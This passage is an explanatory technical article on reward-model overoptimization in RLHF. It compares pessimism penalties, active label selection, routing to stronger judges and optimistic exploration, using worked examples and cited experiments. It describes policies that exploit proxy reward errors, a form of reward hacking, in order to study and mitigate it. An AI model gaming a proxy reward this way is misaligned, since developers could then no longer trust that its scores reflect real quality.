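Pessimism scored slightly higher every time, but it didn't prevent overoptimization, since both methods lost about 50 points between N = 40 and N = 128. The paper's two worked examples suggest why it helped so little. Each gives a 95% interval for the difference in reward between two answers, and both intervals extend 1.16 points on either side of the estimate, even though the questions and answers are very different. If the standard error is nearly the same for every answer, subtracting it hardly changes the ranking, whatever the confidence level.

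Theoretical formulas are limited in a different way, because they depend on quantities the developer doesn't know. In Yu and colleagues' theory, λ must be at least as large as the proxy's sensitivity to unfamiliar features, and doubling λ doubles the bound on the shortfall. Measuring that sensitivity would require knowing which features are spurious. The best γ in Huang and colleagues' analysis depends on the unknown error and coverage, and λ = 1/(2β) can be a hundred times larger than values that worked in practice. Theory is still useful for predicting the direction of a change, for example that a worse proxy needs a larger λ. A confidence level gives a reasonable starting point for a sweep if its standard errors pass the calibration check.

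### Penalties that apply only outside the data

The main penalties differ in what they treat as a warning:

| Penalty | What lowers an answer's score | What the developer sets | Good answers most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum rule | One low proxy score | Number and scale of proxies | Those that one proxy happens to underrate |
| Variance penalty | Disagreement between proxies | λ | Those that few comparisons resemble |
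| Novelty penalty | Features unlike those of the policy's usual answers | λ and the predictor's training data | Those with an unusual style or approach |
| Support penalty | A token that is very improbable under the preference data | A probability threshold | Those that need rare words or symbols |

Dai and colleagues introduced the support penalty. They argue that other forms of pessimism also change the scores of familiar answers, which can make the policy worse even where the proxy is accurate. Their method leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged and gives every unsupported token the lowest possible value.

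To find out which tokens the data support, Dai and colleagues keep the reward model's next-token predictor, which developers normally remove. The model learns to predict human preferences and the text of the preference data at the same time. During PPO, a value network estimates the reward the policy can expect from each point in an answer. If the latest token had a predicted probability of at most 0.0001, the value network's training target is −15, which is below any value it would otherwise learn. The policy therefore learns to avoid such tokens. They prove that an idealized version of this method converges to the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

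An answer can be very unusual as a whole and still pass. If each of its 300 tokens has a probability of 1%, the complete text has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, but every token is far above the threshold. An original idea in ordinary words can therefore avoid the penalty, while a familiar answer may be penalized for a rare technical term. If 0.1% of the tokens in good answers fall below the threshold, 26% of good 300-token answers contain at least one of them, and the share rises with length.

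Dai and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model, with proxies of three sizes, from 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter gold model. At every proxy size, their policy reached a higher gold reward than PPO, with or without a KL penalty, and than the minimum rule and the variance penalty, which each used four proxies. In most of the other runs, the gold reward eventually fell. The policy trained with the variance penalty also gave answers close to the maximum length, while the minimum rule produced shorter ones.

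In a further test without a gold reward model, GPT-4o compared answers from different stages of training. The table gives win rates against the starting model.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Minimum rule | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| Support penalty | 57.5% | 61.5% |

At the end of training, the support penalty also won 56.8% of direct comparisons with the minimum rule. But the description of the ensemble methods mentions no KL penalty, and Coste and colleagues found that pessimistic ensembles needed a small one, so the comparison may understate how well a well-tuned ensemble can perform.

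The threshold replaces λ, but it needs checking too. Values from 0.000001 to 0.0001 worked well, but improvement was slower at 0.001 and at 0.0000001. Dai and colleagues suggest that a high threshold wrongly excludes some supported tokens and a low one lets unsupported tokens through. Varying the value assigned to unsupported tokens between −10 and −25 made little difference.

The method also discards useful information. The proxy still ranked about 60% of pairs with unsupported answers correctly, which is better than chance, but the penalty gives all unsupported tokens the same minimum value. The method doesn't correct errors inside the data either, such as a preference for list formatting. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that if the prompts are unlike the preference data, there may be no supported answers.

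### Are penalties on the whole distribution too conservative?

Yu and colleagues criticize the χ² method of Huang and colleagues as too conservative because it treats all unfamiliar answers alike, whether or not their scores are reliable. The method does have this limitation, because under the χ² penalty the factor by which the policy raises an answer's probability depends only on the answer's score. If B and C have the same score, their probabilities rise by the same factor, even if the proxies agree about B and disagree about C. A penalty on individual answers can treat B and C differently.

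But a developer can lower γ, so the χ² penalty isn't too conservative in general. In the earlier example where 10% of answers scored 0.9 and the rest 0.5, γ = 0.02 was enough to return only the 0.9 answers. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the method with the best γ mostly did as well as best-of-N. Yu and colleagues compared it with caution on only one benchmark, GSM8K, where caution resisted overoptimization better. When they added the χ² penalty to caution, stability was about the same as with caution alone.

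*Best-of-Tails* provides broader evidence, from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and four reward models. As N rose to 1,024, the χ² method stopped improving early and missed gains where the reward model was reliable. However, the paper's χ² formula sets an answer's probability proportional to π_ref · r̂/γ, without the threshold t that Huang and colleagues use, so the weight γ cancels out. In the example with scores of 0.5 and 0.9, this formula returns a 0.9 answer only 17% of the time at any γ. If the experiments used this formula, the early plateau is weak evidence about how a well-tuned χ² penalty performs.

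The criticism is better supported when applied to KL penalties in reinforcement learning. Dai and colleagues found that their policy kept improving past the KL distances at which policies with an ordinary KL penalty had already declined. Distance from the reference policy was therefore a poor guide to where the proxy stopped working.

### Adjusting pessimism for each prompt

A single setting for all prompts is a compromise, and *Best-of-Tails* tries to avoid it by using the distribution of proxy scores. The method scales the scores to lie between 0 and 1, sorts them from highest to lowest as r₍₁₎, r₍₂₎ and so on, and calculates

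κ = (1/K) · Σᵢ log[(1 − r₍K+1₎)/(1 − r₍ᵢ₎)], for i = 1, …, K

where K is about √N. A large κ means that the top scores crowd close to the maximum. The method then sets

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀)

An α near 1 gives the policy for a KL penalty, which strongly favors the highest scores, and an α near 2 gives the paper's more cautious χ² policy. With K = 4 and κ₀ = 0.1, if the five highest scores are 0.98, 0.96, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.80, κ is 1.38 and α is 1.93. If they are 0.62, 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.58, κ is 0.07 and α is 1.40, so the method is much less cautious.

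In experiments on math, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, this adaptive rule reached higher true rewards than the χ² baseline and avoided the decline of best-of-N. But κ measures only the distribution of the proxy scores, not their accuracy, so the rule tends to apply little caution to a prompt with one isolated high score, even if that answer is badly overrated.

In the main setup, κ₀ is also the median of κ across prompts. Half of the prompts therefore get an α above 1.5, however good or bad the proxy is. The method redistributes caution between prompts, but the developer still has to choose the overall amount.

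The estimate of κ is noisy when N is below 50 and can be inaccurate when a pool's scores form several clusters. *Best-of-Tails* also notes that κ₀ and K need validation. A developer who adopts the method should compare it on held-out labels with the best single λ, because a per-prompt rule with more settings can easily fit the noise in a small sweep.

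## Collecting feedback on the answers that caution avoids

Choosing λ well limits how much true reward is lost to caution, but it doesn't reduce the proxies' uncertainty about unfamiliar answers. Only new labels can do that, and a pessimistic system seldom gives unfamiliar answers, so developers who label its output collect few labels on them. The proxies' scores for those answers therefore continue to differ, and the rule continues to reject them. The system can lose true reward by rejecting the same good answer for as long as it is in use.

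### How rejected answers stay uncertain

With the variance penalty at λ = 3, answer B from the earlier example scores 0.86 and answer A scores 0.99, so best-of-N selects A over B whenever both are sampled. If developers label only the answers that users receive, B gets no labels on those prompts, however many labels they collect.

The loop is weaker in reinforcement learning, because a policy under a KL penalty still gives B sometimes. Suppose again that the reference policy produces A 90% of the time and B and C 5% of the time each, and that β is 0.5. Training with λ = 3 lowers B's share to 4.1%, so 1,000 answers from the new policy would still include about 41 like B. If each round's policy becomes the reference policy for the next and B's score stays the same, B's share falls to 1.5% after five rounds. At β = 0.1, it falls to 0.4% after two.

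Restarting every round from the original policy prevents this compounding. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) used a gold reward model to simulate repeated rounds of labeling and training. It found that restarting was the most robust approach, although it leaves less room for optimization. Overoptimization decreased from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

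Restarting doesn't help much if the original policy rarely produces the good answer. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) describes the usual way of collecting new labels as passive exploration, which relies on the policy's randomness to produce new answers.

### Four labels on answer B

To see what labels can do, treat an answer's mean score m and variance v as a Bayesian estimate, so that the true reward follows a normal distribution with that mean and variance. After n ratings that average ȳ, each with noise variance w, the estimate becomes

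new variance = 1 / (1/v + n/w)

new mean = new variance · (m/v + n · ȳ/w)

The table shows the effect of four ratings with w = 1 whose average happens to equal the true reward. Answer D is the one that all five proxies overrate.

| Answer | True reward | Mean, before and after | Variance, before and after | Score at λ = 3, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.7 | 1.70, 1.70 | 0.28, 0.13 | 0.86, 1.30 |
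| C | 0.2 | 1.76, 0.40 | 1.74, 0.22 | −3.45, −0.26 |
| D | 0.2 | 2.00, 1.97 | 0.004, 0.004 | 1.99, 1.96 |

B now scores well above A's 0.99. C's mean falls so far that even the plain mean would rank B above both A and C. Labels can therefore reduce both the need for pessimism and the true performance lost to it. Ratings are noisy, so an unlucky set could still leave B below A. If the errors are normally distributed, B overtakes A about 88% of the time with four ratings and 98% with ten.

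Annotators usually compare answers instead of rating them, and a comparison gives less information. If A's reward is already known, one comparison between A and B gives about as much information as p(1 − p) ratings, where p is the probability that B wins. B leads by 0.7, so p = 0.67, and replacing the four ratings takes about 18 comparisons.

All of this assumes that the variance across proxies behaves like a posterior variance, meaning that it matches the typical squared error of the mean and shrinks with new labels as the formula predicts. D fails the first condition because its error is 1.8 but the proxies hardly disagree, so the formula gives the four ratings almost no weight. It would take more than 50 such ratings to bring D's mean below B's. Hahami and colleagues treat ensemble variance as an approximation that needs calibration, so the earlier check against held-out labels matters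 here too.

In practice, developers retrain the proxies on the new labels instead of updating one answer's score. Retraining also changes the scores of similar answers to other prompts. This is the main reason to collect the labels, since few prompts recur word for word.

### Choosing which answers to label

The obvious plan, labeling the answers on which the proxies disagree most, failed in an early test. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used real human comparisons of summaries. At each step, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human label for the one its selection rule ranked most informative, up to 4,096 labels in total. Neither ensemble disagreement nor two other selection rules did better than choosing at random.

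To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error rose from 0.25 with three members to a maximum of 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. They suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. They also noted that using a fixed pool may understate the benefit of choosing comparisons, because freshly written answers could be more informative.

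More recent results are much better. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model while collecting labels in batches of 64. The method works as follows:

1. Sample 16 answers to each prompt from the current policy.
2. For every pair of answers, let 100 small networks on top of one reward model predict the probability that the first answer wins.
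3. Request a label for the pair on which these probabilities vary most.
4. Update the reward model, the small networks and the policy, then continue with new prompts.

Arbitrary offsets between the networks' scores cancel out in step 3. In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

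With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched ordinary offline training with 200,000. The paper projects a 1,000-fold reduction at a million labels, but that figure is extrapolated from a fitted curve. Part of the tenfold reduction comes from updating the policy during collection, which also helped without an uncertainty estimate. The labels and the evaluations of the final policies both came from a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with human labels.

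Several differences could explain why this worked and the 2022 attempt didn't. The new method labels fresh answers, uses more ensemble members, and adds a fixed random network to each member to keep the members different from one another. No experiment has separated these explanations.

Disagreement alone is also not the best guide to good answers. In the example, it leads developers to compare A and C first, because the proxies disagree most about C. Suppose developers instead rate single answers, and each rating equals the true reward. If they always rate the answer with the highest variance, they rate C three times before they rate B. If they choose the answer with the highest upper estimate, the mean plus one standard deviation, they rate C only once before B, because that rating lowers C's upper estimate from 3.08 to 1.57, below B's 2.23. With upper estimates, developers stop rating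 an answer once it no longer looks promising, even if its reward remains uncertain.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compares nine ways of choosing pairs of answers to label. One of its two new rules, DeltaUCB, selects the pair with the largest possible difference in quality, measured from the upper estimate for one answer to the lower estimate for the other. Both new rules outperformed random choice and existing methods that use uncertainty, including one that picks the most uncertain pair. They matched or beat datasets built without active selection while using as little as a sixth of the labels, although an AI judge supplied those labels.

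The candidates in that study came from 30 open models in 12 families. A developer can use the same approach to label good answers that a pessimistic policy would almost never write but other models do. The developer can also label candidates that best-of-N has already generated and rejected, which requires no new sampling.

None of these selection rules would find D, because its scores look certain. Developers should therefore randomly choose some of the answers they label. Labeling those answers reveals errors even when all the proxies agree.

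### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A system can send an uncertain answer to a better judge instead of penalizing it. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to compare pairs of answers and estimate how far each pair lies from its training data. Pairs beyond a threshold go to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The estimate leaves out uncertainty from disagreement among people, because a stronger judge can't resolve it.

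The table shows accuracy on two public tests of reward models. In the comparison condition, the judge received the same number of pairs, but they were chosen at random.

| Test | Share sent to the judge | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
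| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending 42.5% of pairs to the judge achieves 86% of the improvement from sending all of them. RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can ignore differences in style, needs more calls. There, sending 44.1% of pairs achieves 69% of the improvement.

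The gains were smaller when the researchers used the combined system to train a policy. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the win rate was 28.1% without the judge, 29.8% when the system sent 18.3% of comparisons to the judge, and 28.5% when it sent a similar number chosen at random.

Routing avoids the loss on B only if the judge's verdict favors B, and some judges may be biased toward predictable text. Routing alone also doesn't break the loop. Xu, Lu and colleagues used each verdict once and didn't train the reward model on it, so the next answer like B would be just as uncertain and need another call to the judge. They describe feeding the verdicts back into the reward model as a natural extension, and suggest sending the most uncertain cases to people.

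### Optimism during collection, pessimism in deployment

A third approach uses two policies. An optimistic one seeks out uncertain answers so that annotators can label them, and a pessimistic one serves users. The two policies can share the same data and nearly the same training method, as Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) showed in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*. Their method, VPO, fits the reward model by

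minimize ℓ(r) − sign · α · J*(r), where J*(r) = max over π of E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here ℓ(r) is the prediction loss on the preference data, J*(r) is the best regularized reward that any policy could achieve if r were the true reward, and the weight α sets how strongly J*(r) influences the choice of reward model. The sign is +1 when new labels are available and −1 when the dataset is fixed. Among reward models that fit the data about equally well, the method favors the one with the highest J*(r) when the sign is +1 and the lowest when it is −1. If the model favored under +1 overrates some answers, the policy tries those answers and new labels correct the model.

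Suppose the first and third proxies from the example fit the data equally well. With A's score set to zero in both, the first scores B at 1.4 and the third scores it at -0.1. If the reference policy gives A 95% of the time and B 5%, and β is 0.5, J* is 0.29 higher under the first proxy. The optimistic sign therefore selects the first proxy, and the resulting policy gives B 46% of the time. The pessimistic sign selects the third, and B's share falls from 5% under the reference policy to 4%.

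The example fixes A's score at zero because adding a constant to every reward would raise J* without changing any preference. Cen and colleagues similarly require the average reward of a fixed "calibration" policy to be zero. J* then becomes a simple extra term in DPO, so the method needs no ensemble or explicit uncertainty estimate.

In small simulated problems, the optimistic version lost slightly more reward than a neutral one during the first 100 rounds but less in the long run. When Cen and colleagues trained a language model to summarize Reddit posts using feedback from an AI annotator, the optimistic version's win rate fluctuated more than that of ordinary online DPO but ended up higher. The results were less clear for a 7-billion-parameter chat model. After three rounds, the optimistic version's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, was 22.15%,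 compared with 22.19% for DPO. On multiple-choice science questions with fixed data, the pessimistic version kept its accuracy while DPO's dropped after 1,000 training steps. Cen and colleagues never trained the pessimistic version on data collected by the optimistic one, so their experiments don't show how well that combination works.

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) later proved that maximizing J* in its general form has no effect on the policy under a KL penalty. Under several other penalties, it favors answers that the reference policy already gives often. Practical versions such as VPO avoid this through adjustments like the calibration policy, and Li and colleagues include them as special cases of their own method, GEB. In their tests, VPO's win rate against the starting model was 1.5 points lower than plain repeated DPO's on a Llama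 model and about the same on a Mistral model. The best GEB variants beat DPO by 1.9 and 2.6 points.

The gains were larger where good answers were rare. Li and colleagues trained on 12,000 math problems that the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, could not solve within two attempts. On average across three math tests, the model trained with DPO solved 56.9% of problems within 16 attempts, and the model trained with the best GEB variant solved 62.8%. A program checked the answers during training, so exploration had reliable labels, which are not available for open-ended writing.

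*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) addresses a related risk: that a policy moves away from poorly explored answers before anyone finds out how good they are. Its method calculates an uncertainty bonus from past data and needed fewer labels than strong alternatives.

Deliberate optimism may be unnecessary if the KL penalty is strong. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a method that always trains on the plain reward estimate. For each new comparison, the method draws one answer from the current policy and one from the reference policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, the KL penalty stops the policy from making any answer more than e^(1/β) times rarer than under the reference policy, so every answer still has some chance of being labeled. The total loss on the regularized objective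 then grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

But the bound contains the factor e^(1/β), so it is very loose when β is small. Sampling answers from the reference policy is also a slow way to find rare solutions. If 5% of the sampled answers are like B, it takes about 360 comparisons to get 18 that include such an answer. If only one in 10,000 is like B, it takes about 180,000.

### The cost of exploring and when to avoid it

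At the five minutes per comparison that Gleave and Irving assume, labeling 200,000 comparisons would take one person about eight years of full-time work, and labeling 20,000 would take almost ten months. Routing uncertain cases to a judge needs less human work, but each case adds time. On RewardBench, sending 9.2% of pairs to the judge raised the total time from 107 to 245 seconds.

An optimistic policy also gives worse answers while it learns. If it scores answers by the mean plus the variance, with β = 0.5 and the usual shares of A, B and C, it gives C 85% of the time. Its average true reward is 0.35, versus 1.07 for the pessimistic policy with λ = 1. Four ratings of C that average 0.2 raise B's share from 4% to 28%, but someone has to see the bad answers first. If only annotators see them, the loss is labeling time. Letting the optimistic policy answer 1% of real requests would lower average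 true reward by only 0.007, but most users in that 1% would get C.

Developers shouldn't explore on real users when one bad answer can do serious harm, as in medical advice or when an AI agent takes irreversible actions. Internal exploration is enough if the harm comes only from acting on the answer, but not if producing or testing the answer is itself dangerous, as with working instructions for a weapon.

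Exploration also helps little when nobody can judge the results. If annotators underrate B by more than 0.6 points on average, B will usually still score below A after the four ratings. Those ratings also reduce B's variance, so later labels have less effect and the mistake is harder to correct. Asghari and colleagues expect comparisons to become too difficult for people as answers grow more complex. They suggest that an AI system could explain why one answer is better and a person could check the explanation.

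Where exploration is too risky, developers can have experts write unfamiliar kinds of solutions and compare them with the system's usual answers. This gives the proxies some of the missing data without letting the system try anything new, but it covers only solutions the experts already know.
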